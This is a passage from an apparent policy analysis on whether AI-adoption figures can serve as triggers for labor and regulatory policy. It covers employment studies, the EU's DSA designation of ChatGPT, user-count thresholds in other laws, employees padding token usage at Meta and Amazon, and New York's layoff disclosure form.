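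Firms may also adjust their hiring plans before they deploy any AI, as Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) points out. An insurer that expects software to process simple claims next year has little reason to train new claims clerks this year. It would stop hiring before it used any AI, so a survey of current use would miss the change. A question about which jobs the firm expects to automate might detect it.

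The months since Brynjolfsson and colleagues first published their findings, in August 2025, provide a small test on new data. The shortfall for young workers was 15 percent in July 2025 and 19 percent in June 2026, so the pattern held. But July 2025 was 32 months after ChatGPT's release and June 2026 was 43 months after it, so a straight line would have given

$$15 \times \frac{43}{32} \approx 20\%.$$

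A forecast that extended the trend, without data on AI use, would have been off by only about a point. Adoption was speeding up at the time, so a forecast that relied on it might have been less accurate.

Employment among young workers is another possible early signal. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* tracks it every month, on the theory that some parts of the labor market can act as a leading indicator for the rest. This theory is unproven too, since employment has not fallen among experienced workers as it has among young ones. But payroll data measure jobs directly. If they also arrive as quickly as adoption data, a ministry would need a good reason to prefer adoption data.

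### Danish employers that use AI

The most direct test of actual use comes from Denmark. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) uses a survey that the national statistics office conducted for the study, covering workers in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers and teachers. In the 2024 round, 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces responded. The researchers linked their answers to official monthly records of earnings, hours and occupations through December 2024.

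They then compared how outcomes changed for adopters and non-adopters after ChatGPT's release. Workers whose employers encouraged them to use chatbots earned about 9 percent more than similar workers who neither used chatbots nor were encouraged to. But they had already earned more before ChatGPT existed, so data from a single survey would have made the whole difference look like an effect of AI.

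Two years after the release, the average effect of chatbots on earnings and hours was close to zero, and the estimates rule out effects larger than 2 percent. Even people who used chatbots every day, or reported saving more than an hour a day, earned no more than they otherwise would have. Workplaces that encouraged their use employed as many people as before.

Early-career employment did fall in several exposed Danish occupations, much as in the US. But it did not fall faster at workplaces that encouraged AI. At most, encouragement could have lowered the early-career share of jobs there by a third of a percentage point. About 43 percent of workplaces encouraged chatbots, so the largest possible effect on the total is

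$$0.43 \times 0.33 \approx 0.14 \text{ points,}$$

compared with an actual fall of about 0.6 points. Adoption by employers can therefore explain less than a quarter of the decline.

This is strong evidence against adoption as an early warning, at least up to 2024. But the records end before AI agents became common at work, and comparing workplaces cannot detect effects shared by all of them. If every Danish software company hired fewer beginners because it expected AI to improve, the companies that encouraged chatbots would look no different from the rest. Humlum and Vestergaard mention such hiring freezes and the wider economy as possible causes of the decline.

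By December 2024, however, chatbot users had moved into new occupations more often than non-users, and the earnings of those who moved had grown 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. Too few users moved to raise average earnings. Still, a program for displaced workers triggered by rising adoption would have started when the clearest effect on users was that some were finding better-paid work.

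### Unemployment has not risen with exposure

Massenkoff and McCrory looked for job losses using observed exposure, a measure that takes account of how people actually use Claude. They used the government's monthly household survey to compare unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers with that among the 30 percent who had no observed exposure. The gap had barely changed since ChatGPT's release.

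Their method could detect a relative rise of about 1 percentage point. In a labor force of roughly 170 million, with a quarter in the exposed group, that is over 400,000 people. Job losses on the scale of the 2007–2009 recession would be obvious, but a loss of 200,000 jobs might not be.

They did find that young people were starting fewer jobs in exposed occupations. The monthly rate was 14 percent lower than in 2022, though the result is only just statistically significant. Unemployment data can miss this harm because someone who has never had a job has no previous occupation to report, and may go back to college instead of looking for work.

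Observed exposure has had one apparent success as a predictor, in that it tracks the government's employment forecasts. For every 10 points of additional observed exposure, an occupation's forecast growth to 2034 is 0.6 points lower, while theoretical exposure shows no such link. But observed exposure still has to be tested against actual employment, since this is only agreement with another forecast, and Massenkoff and McCrory themselves say such forecasts have barely improved on simple trends.

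The Budget Lab at Yale University uses a broader approach, comparing how quickly the mix of occupations is changing with how quickly it changed in the early years of computers and the internet. According to Brookings, the mix changed slightly faster in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release than in those earlier periods, but the faster change had begun before the release. The share of workers in highly exposed jobs was steady, and unemployed people were no more likely than before to have come from those jobs. Brookings says the method could miss a small disruption but not a large one. An update on October 14, 2026 again found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

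New graduates would be among the first affected if employers were replacing junior staff with AI. Fairlie and Wu's *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026) examined June, July and August 2026, when many graduates were looking for their first job. Their unemployment did not spike compared with earlier summers. It also did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees, even when the researchers included people who wanted a job but did not count as unemployed. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen over three years for young people with and without degrees. It argues that AI is probably not the main cause, because those without degrees are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI.

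So far, AI has not clearly raised unemployment, which limits what anyone can conclude about adoption as a leading indicator. Anthropic (2026), in an economic policy framework published in June, asks for better data on AI use but chooses the unemployment rate as its primary trigger. If employers mainly adjust by not hiring beginners, young people's prospects could get worse for years without unemployment rising enough to activate that trigger.

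### Missing jobs and slower wage growth

Hiring may have slowed much more than the unemployment rate would indicate. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute, a labor market research group, and the nonprofit RAISE US that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The shortfall comes from people whom employers never hired, and the two organizations consider AI a possible cause.

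The calculation includes no measure of AI use or exposure, and its result depends heavily on the assumed trend. In a workforce of 30 million, for example, growth of 1.5 percent a year adds over a million more jobs over seven years than growth of 1 percent. Assuming the slower trend would eliminate most of a gap of 1.5 million jobs.

Overhiring is a serious alternative explanation here too. The Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) finds that job losses in finance, information and business services began in late 2022, and attributes them to companies correcting pandemic hiring and streamlining operations as well as to automation. Very few firms used generative AI in late 2022, so AI adoption can't have started this decline, though it may have prolonged it.

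RAISE US also has a stake in the subject. It began with more than $500 million for education and training, and its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*). A government should want an independent version of the estimate before tying funding to it, although this stake is no reason to dismiss the estimate.

Layoffs have been less dramatic. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that Goldman Sachs expects employers to hire and fire few people for another year.

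*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study by the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using Claude usage data to decide which were highly exposed. Those occupations had a 6.7 percent decline in real wage growth after 2023 and no detectable change in employment. This is almost the reverse of the ADP result, in which young workers' employment fell and base pay held up.

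The two studies could be compatible, because an average for a whole occupation can hide a fall among its youngest workers, and base pay leaves out bonuses and overtime. But Claude's usage data begin only in 2025, so Edlich and Slok can show which occupations now use AI, but not whether that use began before wage growth slowed. Whether a trigger designer would watch wages or junior hiring depends on which study they trusted.

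### Software developers

Software development should be the easiest case for an adoption trigger. Programmers already account for a far larger share of Claude use than of the workforce. Microsoft reports that developers uploaded 78 percent more code changes to GitHub, its code-sharing site, in early 2026 than a year earlier. Contributions linked to AI agents rose from 83,000 in May 2025 to 2.3 million in March 2026. Adoption in this occupation would have crossed almost any threshold by then.

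But US employment of software developers grew by 8.5 percent in 2025 to a record of about 2.2 million, and in March 2026 it was still about 4 percent higher than a year earlier. Microsoft sells AI coding tools and has a commercial interest in this being true, but the employment figures come from government statistics.

Microsoft's explanation is that cheaper software leads customers to order more of it. Suppose AI multiplies each developer's output by $g$ and the price of software falls in proportion. If a 1 percent fall in price raises the amount customers want by about $e$ percent, the number of developers needed changes by a factor of

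$$g^{\,e-1}$$

With $g$ at 1.5, employers need about 13 percent more developers if $e$ is 1.3 and about 11 percent fewer if $e$ is 0.7. Developers use AI just as much in both cases, so adoption data can't distinguish between them. The value of $e$ could also fall once companies have most of the software they want, so growth in early 2026 doesn't guarantee growth in 2028.

The result for beginners is very different from the total. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe a "precipitous" decline in employment among young developers, though they attribute it to several causes. One may be a change in US tax law in 2022 that stopped companies from immediately deducting the cost of developing software.

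An adoption trigger for software developers would therefore have been a false alarm if its purpose was to warn of job losses across the whole occupation. It would have identified a real problem for people trying to enter the occupation, but probably too late. A rule that named only "job losses among software developers" would leave officials arguing over which group it covered.

### Too few episodes to learn from

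Generative AI has spread through the US economy only once, so even a perfect record in these studies would amount to little more than one success. That spread has happened over about four years, during which interest rates rose sharply, employers reversed their pandemic hiring and remote work became normal. With one episode, rather than the flood engineers' 16 floods, nobody can estimate how often a threshold of 30 or 50 percent would give a false alarm.

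Comparing occupations or states adds information, but less than their number suggests, because the same national events affect all of them. If the outcomes of $n$ occupations have an average correlation of $\rho$ with each other, they carry about as much information about the average outcome as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, 600 occupations are worth about 10. With a correlation of 0.5, the 50 states are worth about two. Adding more of them hardly helps, since the result can never exceed $1/\rho$.

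Comparing regions or states removes some of the influences they share. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs fell by about 21 percent in the West, 13 percent in the Northeast, 9 percent in the Midwest and 7 percent in the South. It fell by about 19 percent in the states that use Claude most, and the decline was smallest in the states that use it least. One would expect this pattern if adoption were causing the decline.

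However, the state usage figures come from a February 2026 release, and most of the decline had happened by then. States with many technology companies may both use Claude more and have had more overhiring to correct. A comparison between states can show where the decline is worst, but not what national adoption rate should have set off a trigger.

Other countries are closer to independent cases. By Microsoft's measure, 31.3 percent of working-age Americans and 31.2 percent of Danes used AI in early 2026, and early-career employment had weakened in occupations exposed to AI in both countries. Adoption was much higher in Norway (48.6 percent), Singapore (63.4 percent) and the United Arab Emirates (70.1 percent). If job losses tend to follow once adoption passes 45 percent, they should appear in those three countries first, and economists could use data from there to set a threshold, then test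 it on American data.

Differences in labor markets complicate comparisons between countries. Most workers in the Emirates are migrants who may have to leave the country if they lose their jobs, so unemployment there could stay low during mass layoffs. Norway and Denmark are more comparable with each other than with the US.

Researchers can also test forecasts fairly by publishing them in advance. Massenkoff and McCrory's ranking of occupations is already public, so anyone can check in 2028 whether the highest-ranked ones lost more jobs than their past growth would have predicted. A statistical agency could publish a similar ranking every year, using fresh adoption data for several hundred occupations. But a recession that began in 2027 would affect nearly all of them at once, so the results would amount to roughly one more episode rather than several hundred separate tests.

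## Laws that already depend on the number of users

Governments can impose duties on a service because it is large, without first proving that its size predicts harm. Several laws already do this when a service's number of users passes a threshold. In August 2026 the European Commission applied the best-known threshold, in the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), to ChatGPT. The case shows how long each step takes when user numbers trigger a law's duties.

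### The 45 million rule

The Digital Services Act (DSA) governs online intermediaries such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. Its strictest rules apply to services with an average of at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Platforms and search engines must publish their user numbers at least every six months, according to the European Commission.

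The strict rules apply to a service that reports enough users only after the Commission designates it as a "very large online platform" or a "very large online search engine", and the Act sets no deadline for that decision. The extra duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the company, and end only if the service stays below 45 million users for a full year. The Commission ended the designation of Stripchat, an adult video site, in May 2025, and the extra duties lapsed four months later, according to PPC Land (2026).

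Designated services must assess and reduce the risks they pose to minors, elections, public security and users' mental health, among other things. They must repeat the assessment every year and before launching any feature likely to seriously affect those risks. They must also undergo independent audits, keep a public archive of advertisements, and give vetted researchers access to data. Fines can reach 6 percent of worldwide annual revenue. Many of these risks grow with use, so a threshold based on the number of users suits them fairly well.

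### ChatGPT's five figures

OpenAI has published five user figures for the EU. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* explains that they cover only ChatGPT search, the feature that looks things up on the web.

| Six months ending | Average monthly EU users | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million | 0.2 times |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million | 0.9 times |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million | 2.7 times |
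| March 2026 | 159.1 million | 3.5 times |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million | 4.1 times |

The second figure was only 3.7 million short of the threshold. It was also nearly four times the first, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* pointed out, so the third was very likely to be above 45 million. If the six-month average grew at a steady rate from March to September 2025, it reached 45 million after

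$$6 \times \frac{\ln(45/41.3)}{\ln(120.4/41.3)} \approx 0.5 \text{ months,}$$

or in the middle of April. OpenAI's reporting period had ended two weeks earlier, and the next one ran until September 30. Use in individual months must have passed 45 million even sooner, because an average lags behind a rising number. ChatGPT as a whole probably had more than 45 million European users before its search feature did.

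### Search engine, platform or both

According to Stieffatre's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms*, OpenAI published the figure of 120.4 million on October 22, 2025. The Commission replied that it was assessing the number. The count is very unlikely to have been the obstacle to designation, because ChatGPT would still have been over the threshold if 60 percent of those users had been counted in error. The harder question was whether ChatGPT is a platform or a search engine, because a chatbot that is neither can't be designated, however many users it has.

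The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites on any subject and returns results in any format. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that ChatGPT clearly fits this definition when it consults the web, which they report it does for 46 percent of queries. They consider it a form of search even when ChatGPT answers from what it learned in training, because the training data include much of the internet and people use the answers to find information. This second argument is weaker, because an answer from training doesn't lead to a particular website, and people also ask ChatGPT for things that have little to do with searching, such as comfort after a breakup.

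ChatGPT is arguably a platform as well. Platforms store what users provide and spread it to the public, and ChatGPT lets users build and share customized versions called GPTs. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people use GPTs. Lorente and Gardhouse conclude that ChatGPT is a hybrid and that OpenAI should have to assess both kinds of risk.

The choice of label also affects liability. The law generally protects platforms from liability for what their users upload. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) argues that calling a chatbot a platform would have implied that the model's answers are somebody else's content, which OpenAI might have welcomed.

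On August 31, 2026, the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine under the Digital Services Act. The Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* describes ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because searching the web is one of the ways it can answer queries.

Lawyers and journalists still disagree about how much of ChatGPT this covers. In Stan's example, a request for the names of candidates in a local election should be covered, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not be. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, suggest that the conversation could be included because companies must assess the "related systems" of a designated service, and the chat function could be one. But they also note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social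 network and not for its private messages.

The answer matters because emotional attachment is one of the harms that make ChatGPT's size worrying. People become attached to a chatbot by talking to it, and rarely by looking up information. On the narrow reading, ChatGPT's popularity has triggered duties mainly for the part of the service that is less likely to cause this harm.

### Where the time went

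The Commission missed its own target for the decision. *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’* (Stieffatre, 2026) reported that in February 2026 the Commission hoped to finish by the end of March. On April 21, *European Commission Moving to Classify ChatGPT as ‘Very Large Online Search Engine’* (Chandler, 2026) cited a German newspaper's report that the decision was days away. *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported that a week later OpenAI had published its next user figure, about 159 million, and the Commission was still assessing the service. The Commission took four more months to decide.

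The table starts from the estimated date on which the six-month average passed 45 million.

| Step | Ended | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the reporting period to end | September 30, 2025 | 168 (estimate) |
| Publishing the figure | October 22, 2025 | 22 |
| Classifying and designating the service | August 31, 2026 | 313 |
| Time allowed for compliance | End of December 2026 | 122 |
| Total | | 625 |

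Classification and designation took half of the total time, and 68 percent of the time after the reporting period ended. OpenAI took only three weeks to publish its count. The other large delay was the wait for the reporting period to end, which quarterly reporting would have shortened by about three months.

The Commission can act faster when it understands the services involved. The first user figures under the DSA were due on February 17, 2023, and the Commission designated 19 services 67 days later. At that pace, it would have designated ChatGPT in late December 2025, and the duties would have begun in late April 2026, eight months sooner.

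WhatsApp is also hard to classify, because it is mostly private messaging but its Channels feature lets people broadcast to the public. Meta first reported more than 45 million EU users for Channels in February 2025, but the Commission did not designate the service until January 2026. Legal difficulty may not explain the whole delay for either service. Hajdari reports in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* that the Trump administration has threatened to retaliate against countries whose digital rules target American companies, so the Commission also had political reasons to hesitate.

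Fixing a trigger in advance is supposed to remove the delay for deciding from the warning-time formula. The DSA fixed its threshold of 45 million users in advance, but left the Commission to decide afterwards whether it applied to a given service. A two-stage trigger could start that work earlier, by requiring the Commission to classify a service once it reached half the threshold. The Commission would then have started on ChatGPT in April 2025, when OpenAI reported 41.3 million users. Even at the same slow pace, it would have finished in early March 2026, and the duties would have begun in July. Some legal work would be wasted on services that never reach the full threshold.

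Enforcement adds more time. The Commission designated the shopping site Temu in May 2024 and fined it in May 2026 for failing to properly assess the risk of illegal products. On the same schedule, a first fine for OpenAI would come in the late summer of 2028. Companies usually start to comply before anyone fines them, but a government that needs a product to behave differently soon should not count on this procedure.

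### Ten thousand business users

The EU's AI Act relies mainly on a compute threshold, but it also contains a user threshold that has attracted much less attention. Annex XIII lists what the Commission should consider when deciding whether to designate a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk, including the model's size, training data, test results and reach. The Commission is to presume that a model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU have access to it. The number of registered end users is a separate criterion and has no set threshold.

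This presumption has less legal effect than the one based on compute. It settles only one item on the list, and the Commission must still decide whether the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. A developer must notify the Commission when it passes the compute threshold, but does not have to notify anyone when it signs up its ten-thousandth business customer.

The threshold of ten thousand is also very low. It is about 0.03 percent of the EU's more than 30 million businesses, while the DSA's threshold is about 10 percent of the population. Any commercially successful model will pass ten thousand, so the threshold is nearly useless for distinguishing between such models.

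The Commission does not appear to have designated any model on this ground, most likely because it has had no need to. The most widely used models come from companies that train well above the compute threshold. The user criteria would matter for a popular model trained with less compute, such as DeepSeek's V3, which used about a third of the threshold. But people can download and run V3 without registering with anyone, so the criteria are hardest to apply to the kind of model for which the EU would most need them.

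### The Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) combines user numbers with a judgment about market power. It is a competition law for "gatekeepers", companies that other businesses depend on to reach customers. The Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if one of its core services, such as an app store or a search engine, has had at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in each of the last three financial years. The company must also have annual EU revenue of at least €7.5 billion or a value of at least €75 billion, and offer the service in at least three member states.

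A company can then argue that its service is not an important gateway despite the numbers. The Commission accepted this argument for Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser in 2023. The Commission can also designate a service that falls below the user threshold, as it did in 2024 with Apple's iPadOS, which had fewer than 45 million end users. The numbers mostly determine whether the company has to prove that its service is not an important gateway or the Commission has to prove that it is.

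Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that the DMA's list of core services includes search engines but not generative AI. They think the DSA decision makes it more plausible that ChatGPT will be designated a gatekeeper, though the DMA's test is more demanding. If 2025 counts as the first of the three years required, ChatGPT search could meet the presumption at the end of 2027. OpenAI would then have two months to notify the Commission, which would have 45 working days to decide. The duties would begin six months after designation, around November 2028. The Commission could act sooner through a market investigation.

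Three years is far too long for a warning, but it makes sense for a law about entrenched power, because a service that is popular for only one year has not locked anybody in. The DMA also improves on the DSA by giving the Commission a deadline once a company has notified it. A legislature that wanted a faster reach threshold could combine the DSA's six-month average with the DMA's deadline. In ChatGPT's case, a deadline of 45 working days from publication would have fallen around Christmas 2025.

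Classification can also benefit a company. Under a Commission decision of July 2026, companies that offer chatbots with search functions can obtain Google's search data if their chatbots meet the DMA's definition of a search engine, according to Search Engine Journal. A company might therefore want its chatbot classified as a search engine under the DMA but resist that classification under another law.

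### California's million users

California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024 as SB 942, has a much lower threshold. It applies to anyone who makes a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in the state and has more than a million monthly visitors or users. The maker must put a hidden label in the images, video and audio the system generates, and give users the option of a visible one. It must also offer a free tool for checking whether its system produced a given file. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day of noncompliance counts as a new violation.

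The law was due to take effect on January 1, 2026, but a 2025 amendment, AB 853, moved the date to August 2. On that timetable, the duties have now applied for four months. The amendment also requires online platforms with more than two million monthly users to show people where content came from, starting in January 2027.

A user threshold suits this law well because labels help the public mainly if the programs that make most synthetic images include them. The threshold spares small developers the cost of building a detection tool, but it leaves some fakes unlabeled, and one convincing fake can do harm even if few people use the program that made it.

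SB 942's duties apply once a system has enough users. No agency has to designate the provider first, which avoids the step that took the EU 313 days. But providers have to judge for themselves whether the law covers them, as firms did under the New York rule that few visibly followed. The Act doesn't specify whether to average the count over several months or whether users outside California count toward the million, so a company with 900,000 users one month and 1.1 million the next could reasonably be unsure whether it is covered. Designation under the DSA is slow, but the list of designated services is public.

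### One service at a time

All four laws attach duties to a particular service, model or company. A single chatbot with 46 million users in the EU would reach the DSA's threshold, but ten chatbots with 30 million users each would not, even though together they might reach most of the population. Measuring each one separately is reasonable for duties that only a provider can carry out, such as an audit of its own product, but it is poorly suited to deciding when to expand unemployment insurance.

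How a service is defined also determines which AI use counts. Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, came under the DSA through X's existing designation, and the Commission opened an investigation into it in January 2026. Google's separate Gemini app has over a billion monthly users worldwide but is not among the three search engines designated so far (Google Search, Bing and ChatGPT). An insurer that uses OpenAI's models through the API to process claims may add nothing to ChatGPT search's user count, even if it replaces half of its clerks.

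The DSA's reporting rule produces a useful statistic. If the EU has about 450 million people, ChatGPT search now reaches roughly 41 percent of them in an average month. This figure measures one product's adoption among people of all ages, and it is published within weeks of the end of each period. It has the same weaknesses as the companies' worldwide user totals, which overlap with one another and count light users the same as heavy ones.

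None of these thresholds depends on how fast a service gains users either. A service that takes ten years to reach 45 million users gets the same four months to comply as one that takes a few months. ChatGPT search gained 79 million monthly users between its March and September 2025 figures, which left regulators little time to study it. It gained 26.5 million between the two most recent figures. When OpenAI's new duties begin in about January 2027, the fastest growth will have been over for 15 months.

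## How adoption figures can be manipulated

A service that must pay for yearly audits once it has 45 million European users has a reason to report a number just below that. Economists call this general problem Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who described it in the 1970s while studying monetary policy. *'That doesn't sound very healthy'* (Roytburg, 2026) gives the usual wording: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

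Adoption figures can be manipulated because they only stand in for something else. Token volume, for example, is a rough sign of work because it normally rises when people do more work with AI. But if a manager rewards employees for using tokens, they will look for the easiest way to use them, which may involve no useful work.

People can distort an adoption figure in four main ways. They can inflate it with AI use that nobody needs. They can hide use, often by leaving a question blank. A company can redefine the unit, so that "user" or "token" covers more or less than before. Or it can publish only the figures that suit it. Much of this involves no false statement, so a ban on lying to regulators would not prevent it.

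Manipulation is easiest to overlook when it redefines the unit being counted. According to Young's *Adoption Telemetry* (2026), Microsoft's dashboard for companies that buy its AI assistant, Copilot, counts an employee as an active user after one intentional action in 28 days. Another Microsoft scheme calls people "habitual" users only if they used Copilot in at least nine of the past 12 weeks. Suppose 1,000 people work in an office, 600 of them open the assistant at least once a month, and 150 of those use it most weeks. The employer could truthfully report an adoption rate of 60 percent or 15 percent. Similarly, The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard* says that reasoning tokens inflated the totals Google presented as a sign of growing adoption.

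### Needless tokens at Meta and Amazon

A Meta employee built a leaderboard that ranked the company's more than 85,000 staff by the number of tokens they used (Munis, 2026, *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*). It was called "Claudeonomics", after Anthropic's model, and gave the top 250 users titles such as "Token Legend". Staff used over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. The top user used 281 billion, about 400 times the average.

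Some employees left agents running for hours to raise their totals. In *The Pulse*, a newsletter about the software industry, Gergely reports that engineers at Meta said people at the top of the ranking produced throwaway work. Gergely estimates that the tokens would have cost $900 million at Anthropic's list prices, and perhaps over $100 million after discounts. Munis values the top user's tokens at $5 per million, and at that price all the tokens would have cost about $300 million. Neither estimate seems to account for cached text, which is much cheaper.

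The leaderboard was one employee's idea, but Meta had given its staff reasons to care about it. The company's head of personnel had told them that "AI-driven impact" would be a "core expectation" in 2026, and a new review system offered large bonuses to the highest performers. The leaderboard went offline two days after the news site The Information wrote about it in April. Meta told *Fortune* that the employee had removed it voluntarily.

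At Amazon, the pressure seems to have come more directly from the company. The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*, which cites the *Financial Times*, reports that Amazon wanted more than 80 percent of its developers to use AI each week and had begun tracking token use on internal leaderboards. Some employees responded by building agents to do unnecessary tasks. Amazon had told employees that token counts would not affect their performance reviews, but several suspected managers looked at the counts anyway. 404 Media's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard after employees cheated* reports that one employee admitted cheating after management complained that they weren't using AI enough.

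Amazon closed an internal AI leaderboard, KiroRank, on May 29 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘We may be flying blind’*). It told staff that KiroRank had achieved its goal of encouraging people to use AI. A spokesperson told the press that KiroRank was an unapproved trial built by employees, and denied that Amazon requires teams to use AI or treats usage as a performance metric (Tech Newsday, *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard*). Several employees thought the real reasons for the closure were cheating and cost. A senior vice president told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI" (Drecksler, *Amazon shuts down employee built KiroRank leaderboard*).

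People also inflate their AI use because they are afraid of being among the lowest users. A new engineer at Microsoft told Gergely they had asked an AI questions that the documentation already answered, and had it build prototypes only to throw them away. Salesforce showed its engineers a minimum expected spend of $170 a month and let them look up their colleagues' spending. Many aimed to spend slightly more than average, which pushes the average up. If the typical engineer spends 5 percent more each month than the previous month's average, spending rises by 80 percent in a year (1.05^12 ≈ 1.8) even if nobody does any more work.

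The pressure to pad usage in these cases came only from managers and colleagues, since no grant or regulation depended on the figures. A trigger that released public money would give whole companies a reason to pad theirs. Unlike employees, companies would have to pay for the tokens. Drecksler notes that Uber had used up its annual budget for Claude Code by April, and that its chief operating officer said AI spending was not matching productivity gains. A company would therefore probably stop padding once the tokens cost more than the reward was worth.

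These accounts come mostly from anonymous employees, so they are good evidence that padding happened but not of how common it was. Even if all 60 trillion of Meta's tokens had been wasted, they would amount to only about 2 percent of what Google processes in a month. Padding on that scale would barely change a worldwide total, but it could make a figure for one company or industry badly wrong. Adoption rates are less vulnerable, because an engineer who already uses AI counts once regardless of how many tokens they waste. They can still be inflated, though, since one pointless question a week would be enough to meet Amazon's target.

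### Who counts as a user in the EU

Companies that face duties under the Digital Services Act have an incentive to keep their user numbers low. The fashion retailer Zalando went to court over its designation as a very large online platform. Zalando sells its own stock and also hosts other sellers through its Partner Programme, but only the hosting makes it a platform under the Act. The dispute was over how many of the site's 83 million monthly users counted as users of the platform.

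Zalando lost its appeal in September 2025 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal*, 2025). Digital Watch's *CJEU confirms Zalando’s status as very large online platform under DSA* explains that Zalando could not separate the people who had seen other sellers' products from those who had not, so the Commission was entitled to count all 83 million. To get below the threshold, Zalando would have had to show that more than 38 million of them, or 46 percent, had not seen any of those sellers' products.

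Counting all of a service's users when the company cannot tell which ones qualify is a good rule for a trigger, because a company that keeps poor records gets the highest possible count. The rule might also apply to chatbots. OpenAI reports EU user numbers only for ChatGPT's search feature. If it could not distinguish those users from people who only chat, the European Commission could arguably count all of ChatGPT's EU users.

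Zalando said it would appeal, and complained to Euronews (2025) that the law is applied unevenly because there is no common counting method. The complaint is reasonable. If 30 million people each visit a site on both a phone and a laptop, one company might report 30 million users and another 60 million, and only the second would be above the threshold.

A reported count slightly below the threshold of 45 million users is not by itself evidence of manipulation, even if it attracts suspicion. Any service that grows past the threshold first passes through the range just below it. The messaging app Telegram reported 41 million users in early 2024, and ChatGPT search reported about the same number a year later. ChatGPT search's next figure was far above the threshold. Tax economists look for "bunching", where many more people report incomes just below a threshold than just above it, but too few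 services have close to 45 million users for that test to work here.

A company can also accept the count but dispute its meaning. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, is challenging in court the presumption that its size makes it a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act. In October 2026 an adviser to the EU's highest court proposed that a company's rebuttal of this presumption should need a "high degree of plausibility." *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past* (Schrepel, 2026) points out that this standard is stricter than ByteDance wanted, but short of near certainty. If the court agrees, raising doubts will not be enough to escape the law.

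### The box that nobody ticked

New York State requires employers with at least 50 employees to give 90 days' notice of a mass layoff. Since March 2025 the notice form has asked whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed, with a box to tick and a space to name the technology. In nearly a year, 162 employers filed more than 750 notices covering almost 28,300 workers, and none cited AI, according to Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?*

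If AI had contributed to layoffs at 2 percent of those employers, and all of them had answered honestly and independently, the chance of seeing no ticks at all would be

$$0.98^{162} \approx 4\%.$$

So either AI was behind very few mass layoffs in New York, or some employers kept quiet about it.

Employers have been more willing to mention AI elsewhere. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 142,393 US job cuts attributed to AI in the first 11 months of 2026, or 21 percent of all cuts. This figure is not directly comparable with New York's, because Challenger counts jobs across the whole country over a mostly later period. But a company may impress investors by announcing that it needs fewer people because of AI, while saying so on a state form can only hurt it. Challenger's number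 may therefore be too high and New York's too low.

Some employers may have been confused. National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) notes that the state added the question without amending the law. Employers may not know whether they have to answer, what counts as automation, or whether AI must be the only cause. The form also misses employers who respond to AI by not hiring, which seems to account for most of the decline in young workers' employment.

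From July 2027, California law will require employers to disclose when AI or other automation causes a mass layoff, and will require the state to publish quarterly totals. This makes the duty to disclose clearer, but Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* notes that the penalties are unchanged.

A bill in New York, the "automation displacement protection act," could make it very expensive for employers to admit that they cut jobs because of AI. It would apply when an employer with at least 50 full-time staff in the state eliminates jobs, or cuts total working time by a quarter or more, largely because of AI or other automation. Affected workers would get 90 days of continued employment, equivalent wages or retraining. For 100 workers who earn $1,000 a week, the wages alone would come to about $1.3 million, but an employer who blamed weak sales for the same layoffs would owe nothing.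 Willful violations would carry fines of up to $10,000 a day, but the state would have to prove that AI caused the cuts.

### New York City's hiring law

Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires New York City employers that use software to screen candidates to commission a yearly bias audit of it, publish a summary of the audit, and tell applicants about the software. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators looked for these documents at 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13.

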